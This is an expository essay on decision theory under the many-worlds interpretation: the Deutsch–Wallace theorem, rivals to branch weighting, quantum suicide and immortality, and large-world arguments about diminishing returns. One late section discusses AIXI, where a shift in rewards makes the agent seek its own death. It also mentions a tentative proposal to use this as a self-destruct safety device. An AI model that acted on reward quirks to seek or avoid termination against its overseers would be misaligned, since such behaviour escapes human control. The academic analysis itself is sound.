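In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality alone requires an agent to treat branch weights as probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace has since turned the argument into a theorem. If the argument is right, an agent that believes in many worlds should maximize expected utility, using each branch's weight in place of a probability.

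### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

The version in Wallace (2009), *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, concerns an agent that chooses among bets on quantum measurements. Each branch that follows contains a future self of the agent, or successor. The main assumptions about the agent's preferences are:

- Ordering: the agent can rank all the bets, and its ranking is transitive.
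- Diachronic consistency: if each successor would prefer one course of action to another, the agent already prefers that they take it.
- Branching indifference: the agent doesn't mind a branch splitting if the split changes nobody's reward.
- State supervenience: only the physical state that a bet produces matters, and not how we describe the bet.
- Continuity: a small enough change to two bets never reverses a preference between them.

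Wallace also assumes that successors can erase the record of a measurement and keep only the reward.

Suppose a device measures an electron's spin, and the "up" and "down" branches have equal weight. One bet pays a prize on up, and another pays the same prize on down. If the agent's successors then erase the result, both bets lead to the same physical state, with a prize in one branch and none in another of equal weight. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two bets with erasure, by state supervenience. No successor minds the erasure, so by diachronic consistency the agent is also indifferent between the original bets and must treat up and down as equally likely.

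Now suppose that up has a weight of 2/3 and the bet pays on up. The successor who sees up can make another measurement that splits its branch into two, each with a weight of 1/3 and the prize. By branching indifference, this makes the bet neither better nor worse. There are now three branches of equal weight, and two contain the prize, so the original bet is as good as a two-in-three chance of the prize. Wallace extends this method to all other weights.

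The last step gives each reward a utility using von Neumann and Morgenstern's tickets, with branch weights instead of chances. The agent then prefers whichever bet has the higher weighted sum of utilities.

The theorem doesn't restrict the shape of the utility curve. Wallace notes that it isn't irrational to refuse to stake your house on a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning Microsoft. An agent can therefore be linear in weight and still have diminishing returns within each branch. Its threshold in the example gamble is the same as in a single world, so we couldn't tell from its choices whether it believed in many worlds.

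The theorem does rule out the risk-weighting agent with r(p) = p². When a coin toss gives this agent everything on tails and the example gamble on heads, the agent favors gambling before the toss if p is above about 1.5%, but once the coin has landed heads, it does so only if p is above 10%. If the coin is quantum and p is 5%, the agent wants its successor on heads to gamble, but that successor prefers the sure 1%, which violates diachronic consistency. Wallace defends this principle by arguing that branching happens constantly, so an agent in regular conflict with its successors could never carry out a plan. People who think risk weighting is rational in a single world will probably not find this decisive, since they already accept such conflicts there.

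Most of the dispute is about the assumptions, but Howard Barnum and colleagues criticized the logic of Deutsch's proof early on. Wallace replies in *Everettian Rationality* that the flaw they found disappears if we assume that many worlds exist. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) also identifies problems in Wallace's later formal proof and suggests corrections.

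### Greaves's caring measure

If all the outcomes happen, it is not obvious what the "probabilities" in the theorem measure. The philosopher Simon Saunders argued that someone about to make a measurement should feel uncertain which successor they will become. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues instead that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about. Alice knows that one successor will see up and another will see down, and there is no further fact about which of them will really be her.

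Greaves argues that Alice can use decision theory anyway. In a single world, she considers many possible futures because she doesn't know which one is real, but with many worlds she considers them because they are all real futures of hers. The weight of a branch measures how much she should care about her successor in it.

Suppose Alice dislikes olives as much as she likes chocolate. If she signs a form, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. According to Greaves, Alice should sign if the spin-down branch has more weight, because more of her future lies there. Greaves doesn't mean that this branch contains more copies of Alice or that her successor in it is more real.

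Greaves accepts Deutsch's conclusion but doubts that his argument compels anyone to accept it. Deutsch assumed that a rational agent doesn't care how a device measures a quantity, provided that the quantity, the initial state and the payoffs are the same. But two devices can measure the same quantity and cause different amounts of branching, so an agent that cares about branching would have a reason to prefer one of them. Wallace's later proof derives Deutsch's assumption, but it relies on branching indifference, which the same agent would reject.

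Greaves thinks we should accept as more or less basic that a rational agent cares about branches in proportion to their weight, partly because the alternatives are so poor. The philosopher David Papineau points out that acting on ordinary probability is no better justified, since philosophers have no agreed explanation of why someone who wants a good result should do what makes it probable.

### Counting branches equally

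The most natural alternative is to count every branch equally, since every successor is equally real. An agent could add up the value in all the branches or average it across them.

If the agent adds up utility across branches, counting each branch equally, the future matters more with each split. Suppose the agent's branch splits in two every second. A pleasure postponed by a minute then occurs in 2⁶⁰ branches, about a billion billion, instead of one. The agent would postpone every pleasure for as long as it could and get every pain over with immediately. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper he may no longer endorse, Wallace (2005) admits that wanting as many successors as possible doesn't seem unreasonable in itself. But an agent with this aim would have to keep track of every microscopic event that causes branching, such as radioactive decay, even in the distant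 future.

An agent that averages doesn't have this problem, but it can raise its calculated chance of winning by making pointless measurements. If it wins in one branch and loses in another, it counts its chance of winning as one half. If its successor in the winning branch then makes a measurement with two possible results, it wins in two of three branches, so the chance becomes two thirds. A measurement with 99 possible results would raise it to 99%. No successor is better off, but the agent would now accept the example gamble even if the winning branches had a total weight of one in a billion.

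Wallace's main reply is that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Branches form through decoherence, in which interactions with the surroundings stop parts of the quantum state from interfering with each other. We can describe the result more or less finely, and a finer description contains more branches. If the description is too fine, the branches start to interfere again, but there is no exact point at which this happens. Greaves adds that a slight change in how we divide up the quantum state can greatly change the number of branches with a given outcome but barely changes their total weight.

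Counting branches also conflicts with what physicists observe. If 100 photons hit the mirror one after another, with 90% of the light reflected and each photon leading to two branches, there are 2¹⁰⁰ branches at the end. The branches where at least 80 photons bounce off have 99.9% of the weight, but they make up fewer than one in a billion of the total. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) makes the general point that if observers count equally, almost all of them see the Born rule fail.

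These are good reasons to reject counting, but they don't show that weight is what matters. *The measure problem* denies that the many-worlds theory itself gives weight any special status. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) treats the failure of counting as an obstacle to making sense of probability in many worlds at all.

In *One world versus many* (2009), the physicist Adrian Kent makes a similar point by imagining people who know that they live in simulations that keep splitting. They would like to value all their successors equally, but they can't find out how many there will be. The simulators write a number in each successor's sky, and these numbers add up in the same way as branch weights. Valuing each successor by the number in its sky may be the only consistent rule these people can follow, but the numbers mean nothing, so the people have no real reason to follow it.

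Kent also objects that weights, like branch counts, are vague. If branches have no exact boundaries, the total weight of the branches in which the agent wins has no exact value, so a precise ranking of bets is impossible. This is a fair criticism of a theorem that assumes such a ranking, but weights are much less vague than branch counts. A slight change in how the branches are described might move a weight from 10% to 10.0001% but multiply the number of branches by a thousand.

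Some recent work tries to make branch counting agree with branch weight. In 2021, Saunders proposed dividing the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude and counting them. An outcome with nine times the weight of another then has nine times as many branches, so the count reproduces the Born rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that neither quantum mechanics nor Saunders's own conception of probability gives a reason to divide the state this way. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) claims to recover the Born rule by counting universes as they continue to branch after a measurement.

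Other approaches don't rely on preferences or counting. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) finds that only the Born weights remain consistent when we describe the records of a measurement in more detail. According to *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argue that someone who doesn't know which branch they are in should follow the Born rule instead of treating the branches as equally likely. These results could explain why weight is the right measure for prediction, but an agent would still need a reason to distribute its concern in the same way.

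### Price's objection about fairness

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that an agent that believes in many worlds faces a problem of fairness that has no counterpart in a single world. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to grow a copy of his left leg to replace the missing one, with a small risk that he will lose both legs. The offer seems worth accepting. He then learns that the clinic will copy his whole body, take the leg from the copy, and leave the copy to wake up with no legs.

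This makes the operation much less appealing, and Price says that it wouldn't help to learn that the copy is in another branch with very little weight. We can ordinarily accept a small risk of disaster because the unlucky version of ourselves will probably never exist, but if there are many worlds, he certainly will. An agent might therefore refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum so that others can have a little more. It might also like lotteries, since they can make one successor rich at a trivial cost to each of the rest.

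Kent lists several rules that an agent with such concerns could follow and says that each is coherent. The rules lead to very different choices in the example gamble.

| What the agent maximizes | Accepts the gamble when the winning branches' weight exceeds |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, with linear utility | 1% |
| Weighted average, with square-root utility | 10% |
| The worst-off successor's utility | never |
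| The best-off successor's utility | 0% |
| The median successor's utility | 50% |

Wallace replies that an agent's utility function can capture most of Price's concern. If the agent gives very bad outcomes a very low utility, it will reject bets that harm some successors for the small benefit of others. An agent that refuses to accept suffering in any branch, however low the branch's weight, violates continuity. A person in a single world who refuses to accept any chance of suffering violates it too, so many worlds add no new difficulty.

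This reply works if the agent is concerned for its worst-off successors, but not if it cares about equality itself. Price compares a will that leaves $1,000 to each of seven children with one that leaves $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will is worse for nobody, but many people would call it unjust. An agent that felt this way about its successors would deny six of them an extra $100 that each would want, which violates diachronic consistency. It would also prefer a bet on an unknown digit of π to a quantum bet with the same odds, because in the bet on π its successors would all win or all lose. A utility function that depends only on what happens within each branch can't express that preference.

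According to Price, Greaves answered that fairness matters between different people, whereas these successors are all the same person. Price replies that decision theory is about what an agent cares about when it chooses, whether or not the beneficiaries are its own future selves. If an agent can have preferences about the whole set of branches, then rationality alone doesn't force it to maximize a weighted average, any more than it forces a parent to maximize the total wealth of their children. An agent whose value is concave in the total across all branches also has a preference about the whole set.

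On Price's argument, the weighted average is one reasonable preference among others, but the alternatives may not appeal to an agent who has to live with the results. Adam Elga gave the example of a student who prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace points out that the successor who gets history could switch to physics without harming the physicist in the other branch. If that successor would rather not switch, then studying history as part of this plan is a different and better outcome for them than studying it otherwise, and ordinary expected utility can represent the preference.

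### Objections from Albert and Kent

To test the theorem, the philosopher David Albert invented a rule that nobody would defend. An agent following the rule multiplies each branch's weight by its own body mass in that branch, because there is "more of" the agent where it is fatter. If the agent makes an even bet and its winning successor is twice as heavy as its losing one, it treats the chance of winning as two thirds.

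Wallace replies that this agent violates diachronic consistency. It doesn't care about dieting for its own sake, but it wants its successors in good branches to gain weight and those in bad branches to lose it. The successors have no reason to cooperate, so the agent might have to hire someone to enforce their diets. Wallace's reply seems sufficient for an agent that wants to make plans. But Albert's rule shows that we can't derive the Born rule from "all branches are real" without some principle about how an agent should relate to its successors.

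Albert also objects, and Kent agrees, that even if it is rational to act *as though* the world were a certain way, the world may not be that way. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because the Born rule predicts what they observe, and a rule about how to care for one's successors doesn't obviously explain those observations.

Kent illustrates the gap with two more simulated multiverses, in which pressing a button produces a 0 or a 1. In the first, the simulators create three copies of the world with a 0 for every copy with a 1. An agent has reason to give the 0 outcome three times the weight, and after many presses most inhabitants will have seen about 75% zeros. In the second, the simulators create one world with each result, but all experiences in the world with a 0 are three times as intense. The agent has just as much reason to care more about that world, but most inhabitants will see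 about 50% zeros, so the agent can't use the weights that guide its concern to predict what it will see.

In a third multiverse, there are no weights, but the inhabitants believe that there are and try to learn them from experience. Kent considers a method that Greaves developed with the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Everyone who uses it will conclude from the evidence that the frequencies in their own branch are the true weights and that branches with other frequencies hardly matter, but they will all be wrong because there are no weights to learn.

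Greaves had offered an argument for connecting care and evidence, but calls the connection a conjecture. If a person's degree of care for a branch determines which bets they accept on its outcome, then they can be led into a loss in every branch unless they update their beliefs in the standard way. *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud, 2011) responds that Kent's worries about many worlds also affect single-world theories, and that Kent's proposed replacement for probability has conceptual problems too.

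Kent's practical objection is weaker. A branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the weighted average by 100,000, so an agent can't safely ignore low-weight branches when it calculates. But the same is true of tiny probabilities in a single world if utility has no lower bound. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging, and it gives no special reason to reject branch weights.

### Mallah's account of measure

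In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), the physicist Jacques Mallah gives a more direct reason to care about weight. He argues that a branch's importance depends on the amount of consciousness in it, which he calls its measure. A branch with more measure has, in effect, more people in it, and the good of more people outweighs the good of fewer. The chance that a typical observer sees some outcome is the measure of the observations of that outcome divided by the total measure.

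If measure is proportional to weight, this account answers both Price and Kent. The agent can give less importance to a low-weight branch because it contains less suffering, and it should expect to find itself in a high-weight branch because most experience occurs there. Kent's first simulated multiverse has the same structure. *Quantum fractionalism* (2019) describes a similar, earlier proposal of Deutsch's, in which the world consists of infinitely many universes. A branch is a set of identical universes, and their share of the whole equals the branch's weight.

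It is hard to show that measure is proportional to weight. Deutsch's earlier proposal postulates it. Kent thinks that adding any such postulate undermines the main attraction of the many-worlds theory, which is that it adds nothing to the quantum equations. Mallah doesn't assume the proportionality and hopes that a computational account of the mind can settle the question. He says that if this account implied a rule other than the Born rule, it would refute the standard form of the many-worlds theory.

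Mallah also thinks that Wallace's proof hides its most important assumption. The agent is supposed to be indifferent when a record is erased or a branch splits further, because its reward stays the same. But if either process changed the amount of consciousness in a branch, the agent would have a reason to care. And if the number of branches is undefined, it doesn't follow that weight is the right measure, since there might be no right measure.

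On this account, being linear in weight is a case of being linear in the number of lives, so arguments about the value of copies also apply to quantum branches. Suppose an agent thinks that more of the same experience has diminishing value, and so values each branch by the square root of its weight. It will care about a 90% branch only three times as much as a 10% branch, instead of nine times. But if the larger branch splits into two slightly different branches of 45% each, its total value rises from 0.95 to 1.34. The agent's choices would then depend on how finely it divides the branches, which is also why branch counting fails.

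Measure also differs from probability because its total can change, while probabilities always add up to 1. When someone dies in half of their branches, the amount of their conscious life falls by half. Mallah argues that an agent should count this as a loss, just as it would a fall in the number of people, and that ignoring it leads to the fallacy of "quantum immortality".

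## Counting only the branches in which one survives

In a many-worlds universe, an agent can die in some branches and live on in others. If it ignores the branches in which it dies, it will accept a gamble even on terrible terms, as long as losing kills it. This idea comes from the quantum suicide thought experiment. Quantum immortality is the related claim that one should always expect to go on living.

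According to *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, several people thought of the experiment independently. The physicist Euan Squires seems to have been the first to write about it, in 1986. The roboticist Hans Moravec followed in 1988, but the experiment attracted little attention until the physicist Max Tegmark described it.

Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, imagines a gun that measures a particle's spin at each pull of the trigger. It fires on one result and clicks on the other, and both have equal weight. If an experimenter stands aside for ten pulls, she hears a random mixture of shots and clicks. If she stands in front of the gun, any version of her that is still alive has heard ten clicks. Tegmark concluded that she should be certain of hearing clicks, and that ten of them would let her reject single-world theories with 99.9% confidence. But in branches with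 99.9% of the weight, her assistant sees her die. Tegmark now thinks she should expect only the ordinary chance of survival.

### How p cancels

As a rule for making decisions, this is the survivors' average, which divides the weighted sum of utility over the surviving branches by their total weight. If a quantum device decides the example gamble and losing kills the agent instantly, only the winning branches count and the gamble is worth

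p × u(1) / p = u(1)

Any agent that prefers everything to 1% therefore accepts at any p above zero, even the bounded agent that needed a 63% chance in the first table.

At p = 0, the formula gives 0/0, which leaves the value of certain death undefined. The agent could add a rule that certain death is the worst option. It would then rank the gamble last if the winning branches had no weight, but value it as highly as owning everything if they had a weight of one in 10³⁰. This violates Wallace's continuity assumption.

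The rule can also make an agent disagree with its own living successors. Suppose an agent with linear utility tosses a quantum coin. On tails it survives with nothing, and on heads it is offered the example gamble, with p at 0.1%. Before the toss, the agent wants its successor on heads to take the sure 1%, because that plan is worth 0.005 and gambling is worth 0.001, since nearly all the survivors would then have nothing. But the successor on heads ignores the tails branch and prefers to gamble. This violates diachronic consistency, which the Deutsch–Wallace theorem assumes, so anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions has to reject the survivors' average.

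### Predicting survival and preferring the gamble

An agent can believe that it will experience survival without wanting to gamble. It predicts that some successor will have further experiences and that none will experience being dead. To prefer the gamble, the agent must also hold that branches without a successor don't matter.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in a 2001 lecture that the prediction follows if many worlds exist, though he didn't think they do. His reason, according to *Expecting Immortality* (2007), is that nobody experiences being dead, so nobody should expect to experience it. The paper replies that we may be able to have negative expectations, in which we don't expect any further experiences.

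*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the prediction by separating two questions. The first is what will happen, which the ordinary branch weights determine. The second is which futures I should expect to find myself in, and only futures that contain me are relevant to it. Similarly, someone who wonders what kind of home they could give a child can ignore the futures in which they have no child. Branches without a survivor are left out of the calculation, not given a utility of zero. If they were given a utility of zero, the gamble would be worth p × u(1), and the linear agent would again need a chance above 1%.

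The comparison with a child supports the prediction better than the preference, because people deciding whether to have a child can't consider only the futures in which they have one.

Miller and Turchin, who take quantum immortality seriously, describe a puzzle about predicting one's own survival. A sleeper survives the night if a guess at an unknown digit of π is right or seven quantum coins all land heads, and otherwise dies. The guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. Given survival, the probability that the guess was right is about 93%. Yet it seems absurd for someone who is certain of surviving to go to bed 93% confident in a random guess. The coins guarantee a survivor in some branch whatever the digit is, so the certainty that someone will survive is not evidence about the digit.

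If the example gamble depended on a digit of π, a wrong guess would leave no survivor in any branch. Many worlds would then not guarantee that the agent survives somewhere, and the average over survivors would be undefined if the agent lost.

### The case for counting every branch

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau asks why an agent should count only its living successors instead of all future branches. He considers and rejects three possible reasons.

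- Perhaps only experiences have value. But someone can sensibly care whether a secret garden will flourish after their death. And even if only experiences have value, a branch without them is worse than a branch with good ones, which is enough to make death count. This reason would also excuse ignoring death in a single world.
- Perhaps survival has a probability of 100%, because the survivor will later be certain of it. Papineau calls this premature renormalization. When the agent has to choose, the branches in which it survives have only half the weight.
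- Perhaps a branch exists only if a mind observes it. Some theories imply this, but in the usual many-worlds theory decoherence produces branches with or without observers.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects to the second reply on the grounds that many worlds has no objective probabilities, only weights. The dispute is about how these weights should guide choices when some branches have no survivor.

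According to the same paper, the physicist Sean Carroll points out that many of us dread sudden oblivion for its own sake, and that the branches in which it happens are as real as the others. Winning a million dollars in another branch is little comfort if you lose a dollar in this one. Likewise, the successors who survive can't make up for those who die. Wallace argues that if we shouldn't expect death because we can't experience it, we shouldn't expect it in a single world either. The paper answers that in a single world nobody continues the dead person's mental life, while in many worlds someone does. Wallace admits that he has no conclusive argument.

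Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, imagines that the losers bleed to death over several minutes. The experiment is then obviously a bad idea. Once the losers are dead, the survivors are in exactly the same physical state as if the losers had died at once, so a quick death doesn't make the final result any better. This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on what anyone should expect to experience. Mallah wrote the paper partly because some people had considered acting on the idea of quantum immortality.

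*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies to all such arguments that nobody can prove the survivors' average irrational without adding a rule about what agents may care about. Adding one is awkward for people who like the many-worlds theory for its few assumptions. The paper is right that physics doesn't settle what to value. But an agent is then equally free to care about every branch, and one who dislikes dying in any of them can refuse the gamble without an extra rule.

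Whether survival is evidence for many worlds is a separate dispute. Papineau says it isn't, because many worlds makes it certain that someone survives but no likelier that *I* do. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* responds that this assumes an "I" beyond body and mind that could have ended up in the other branch, and that the same reasoning would rule out using many universes to explain why ours is suitable for life. Mallah argues that if 200 people out of 10 billion try the experiment, about 100 survive whether or not many worlds is true, so being one of them isn't evidence either way.

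The paper's last argument for the survivors' average is a story. Physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors, which have been running for over twenty years, should have destroyed the Earth within minutes by setting off a collapse of the vacuum that spreads at the speed of light. The paper predicts that people would eventually stop being afraid and come to believe in quantum immortality, and it treats this as support for the belief. But only the survivors are left to feel calm, and they would feel the same way no matter how many branches the reactors had destroyed.

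### Survival with injury

Lewis found the prediction terrifying. Most dangers can injure people without killing them, and after a serious accident, branches with a badly injured survivor usually have far more weight than branches with a healthy one. An agent that ignores the branches in which it dies should therefore expect a serious accident to leave it badly injured. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (Bruce, 2004) quotes the end of Lewis's lecture, where he predicts "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death".

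Bruce applies this to a lottery player who arranges to die unless the ticket wins. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100 million and the arrangement has a 1% chance of causing injury instead of death, the injured losers outweigh the healthy winners by a million to one.

Suppose that in the example gamble the agent also survives, badly damaged, in 1% of the losing branches, by weight, and that this outcome is as bad for it as owning everything is good. An agent with linear utility that uses the survivors' average now accepts only if p is above about 1%.

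Bruce reports several replies to Lewis. Deutsch expects that in most branches where he lives to a very great age, medicine will have kept him reasonably healthy. Tegmark and Wallace think that consciousness can dwindle to almost nothing instead of stopping all at once. If they are right, ordinary deaths lead to neither endless suffering nor immortality. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) treats the problem as a question of which successors count as the same person.

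### Caring about others, or about total weight

The survivors' average appeals only to an agent thinking of its own future experience. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* applies the rule only to this kind of value and excludes concerns such as the grief of one's family. Tegmark's experimenter may leave behind a family and an assistant in branches that carry nearly all the weight. If she cares about them, she can't ignore those branches just because she isn't alive in them.

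An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to ignore the branches in which it dies either. A branch in which it dies before making any paperclips is a branch without its paperclips. If its utility is linear, it still needs a chance above 1%. Someone who cares about the total amount of consciousness, as Mallah does, also counts the deaths as a loss.

Applying the survivors' average to everyone at once would be worse. Bruce imagines a network that monitors every brain and painlessly destroys the planet as soon as anyone is unhappy. Everyone in the surviving branches is happy, so the average is perfect, even though hardly any inhabited branches are left. Maximizing average well-being in a single world has a similar problem, because killing unhappy people can raise the average.

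### Death in universal agents

An artificial agent can end up assigning its own death a value that nobody chose. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI, which no computer could run exactly, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

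AIXI is designed to receive an observation and a reward at each step. But some of the programs that represent its hypotheses stop without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 90%, the agent estimates a 10% chance of death. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death meant a reward of 0 at every later step.

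Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but here it can reverse them. Suppose one action kills the agent and another brings a reward of 0.5 at every step. Averaged over time, death is worth 0 and living is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, makes living worth −0.5. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative, and seeks it if they are negative. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but note that a suicidal agent is also dangerous.

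They also show that surviving makes AIXI overconfident. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident in a hypothesis that predicts the same observations without any risk. If it keeps surviving, its estimate of the danger on its actual path falls towards zero, whatever the true danger is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. The people in the reactor story are in the same position.

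In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. It may just mean that a hypothesis failed to make a prediction. The agent could then treat what follows as unknown and prepare for the worst, like the maxmin agents with Ellsberg's urns. Or it could rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which is the same as dividing by the surviving weight.

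In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The first payment counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. The first row below gives the values Wyeth and Hutter calculate, and the other rows give the values under the alternative interpretations.

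| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 1 | 0.67 | safe |
| Ignorance, with 1 as the lowest possible reward | 1 | 1.33 | risky |
| Rescaled away | 1 | 2 | risky |

### What not existing is worth

A utility function has to give non-existence a definite value on the same scale as everything else. For an agent that is linear in resources, let d be the utility of a branch in which it dies, with 0 for surviving with nothing and 1 for owning everything. If losing the example gamble means death, the agent accepts when

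p + (1 − p)d > 0.01

| Utility of dying, d | Accepts when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| −1 | 50.5% |
| −0.1 | 10% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0% |

Leaving the dead branches out of the average implicitly sets d, because it has the same effect as giving each of them the average utility of the survivors. In the example gamble, all the survivors own everything, so the agent treats death as being as good as owning everything.

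## Whether a very large world makes diminishing returns irrelevant

An agent that counts every branch, including those in which it dies, may have diminishing returns in the total across all of them. It is then cautious about gambles on fixed facts, such as a digit of π, and risk-neutral about quantum gambles. But if the total is vast compared with anything the agent can affect, the diminishing returns may make no practical difference.

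### A digit of π or a quantum die

In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Wei Dai imagines that a powerful being called Omega visits every branch containing a version of you and offers each version the same choice. Under option A, Omega destroys the universe if the trillionth digit of π equals the trillionth digit of e. Under option B, Omega destroys it if a random digit generated by a quantum device is 0. If you can't work out the digits, each option carries a 10% risk. But A destroys either every branch or none, while B certainly destroys a tenth of them by weight.

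Dai prefers B because something is sure to survive, as with the 100 simulated worlds. Dai's real examples of logical risks include the possibility that dangerous synthetic biology is easy and that making AI safe requires very difficult global coordination. Physical risks include nuclear war, natural pandemics and asteroid strikes, as well as the risk that humanity happens to fail to coordinate on AI even though the coordination needed wasn't very hard.

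An agent that considers all its counterparts can treat a danger such as an asteroid strike as a physical risk even if the matter is already settled where it lives. An asteroid that is already on course for Earth is on course in every branch that split off recently. But Omega's offer goes to every branch that contains a counterpart, and many of those have long separate histories, with their asteroids in other places. A strike would therefore wipe out only one group of branches.

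One critic asked why any of this should matter, using the example of two koalas in separate rooms. Either both die with probability one half, or one of them, chosen at random, dies for certain. Each koala has the same chance of dying either way. We may prefer to save one for certain because survivors can repopulate the other room, but that requires a door between the rooms, and branches have no such connection. Dai suggested some indirect connections. If we live in a simulation and could escape into a larger universe, the survivors from our various branches might have to share it, and fewer survivors would get larger shares. This is very speculative, and the critic replied that similar connections might lead to simulations of worlds in which π has different digits.

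### Diminishing returns on the total

A reader of Dai's post gave a simpler reason, which needs no doors. Let U be the value of the total number of happy people in all branches, M the number of branches, and N the number of happy people in a branch that survives. With a 50% physical risk, half the branches survive for certain, so the value is

U(MN/2)

With a 50% logical risk, it is

½U(0) + ½U(MN)

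If U is concave, the first is larger. The reader's returns diminish because having some humans matters more than having more of them. The formula counts branches, which have no exact number, but it works equally well with weights. If T is the total when everyone survives, a physical risk of q reduces it to (1 − q)T.

Dai asked how much more risk we should accept under option B before we become indifferent. With a square-root U, expected utility under the 10% logical risk is 0.9√T, which equals √(0.81T), so that risk is as bad as a 19% physical risk.

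| Logical risk | Equally bad physical risk, U = √x | Equally bad physical risk, U = 1 − e^(−10x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 54% |
| 10% | 19% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 93% |

The agent in the last column measures x as a share of T. It is so close to its ceiling that a tenth of the branches gives it nearly two thirds of the value of all of them, so it will sacrifice most branches to avoid a small chance of losing them all.

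These agents' neutrality about quantum gambles also has extreme results. In a single world, the square-root agent refused the first round of Cowen's double-or-nothing game. If a quantum coin decides each round and the agent applies its square root to the total, it plays, because every round raises the total by 2%. After 100 rounds, it has emptied all but 6 in 10³⁰ of the branches by weight, and it considers this an improvement. Concavity over the total therefore doesn't protect against the gamble that makes most people want concavity.

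Most real gambles combine uncertainty about a fixed fact with variation across branches. Suppose that whether a plan to win everything is workable is a fixed fact, that the probability it is workable is l, and that a workable plan succeeds in a share q of branches. Suppose also that nothing else contributes to the total. The square-root agent values the plan at l√q and the sure 1% at 0.1. The three plans below all have an overall chance of success, lq, of 3%.

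| Chance that the plan is workable, l | Success if workable, q | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.17 | gamble |
| 50% | 6% | 0.12 | gamble |
| 30% | 10% | 0.09 | sure 1% |

### Hubinger's argument from a large multiverse

In these examples, the whole total was at stake. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that this is almost never true, and that an agent should therefore be linear in whatever it finally values, even if its returns diminish. His argument applies only to final value, not to money or other resources.

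Hubinger supposes that an agent's utility is a smooth function of the number of happy humans, with returns that diminish but never reach zero. We live in a huge multiverse, if only because of quantum branching, so the total number of happy humans is enormous and nothing that happens in our universe changes it much. The agent therefore moves along only a tiny stretch of its utility curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

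To see how good the approximation is, let B be the value that exists whatever the agent does, and x the value it adds. Then

U(B + x) ≈ U(B) + U′(B)x + ½U″(B)x²

The first term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. The second is linear in x. The third contains the diminishing returns, and for a square-root U it is x/(4B) times the size of the second. If the rest of the world contains 100 times as much as the agent could ever add, the third term is at most about 0.25% of the second, so utility is almost linear in x.

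The table shows how this applies to the square-root agent, with B in multiples of everything at stake. Both the example gamble and the logical risk depend on a fixed fact.

| Value elsewhere, B | Accepts the example gamble above | Physical risk as bad as a 10% logical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 4.6% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 1.02% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 1.002% | 10.02% |

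The distinction between physical and logical risk matters less as the diminishing returns weaken. Dai's preference for the quantum device therefore depends on Omega's threat covering nearly everything of value. If most good lives are in places that contain no version of you, and Omega leaves those places alone, the two options are almost equally bad.

### How large the background is

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves related results for a range of views that don't simply add up the value of lives. With a large enough background population, each of these views ranks options the same way as some additive view. Average utilitarianism, for instance, agrees with a view that adds up how far each new life's welfare exceeds the background average.

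In their illustration, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise everyone to 2 or create n new people at 1.5. Average utilitarianism ranks the first option higher however large n is, because the second can never bring the average above 1.5. But suppose the world has also contained 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals with an average welfare near zero. Each option then raises the average only slightly, in proportion to the welfare it adds, so creating new people ranks higher once n passes about 6.7 billion.

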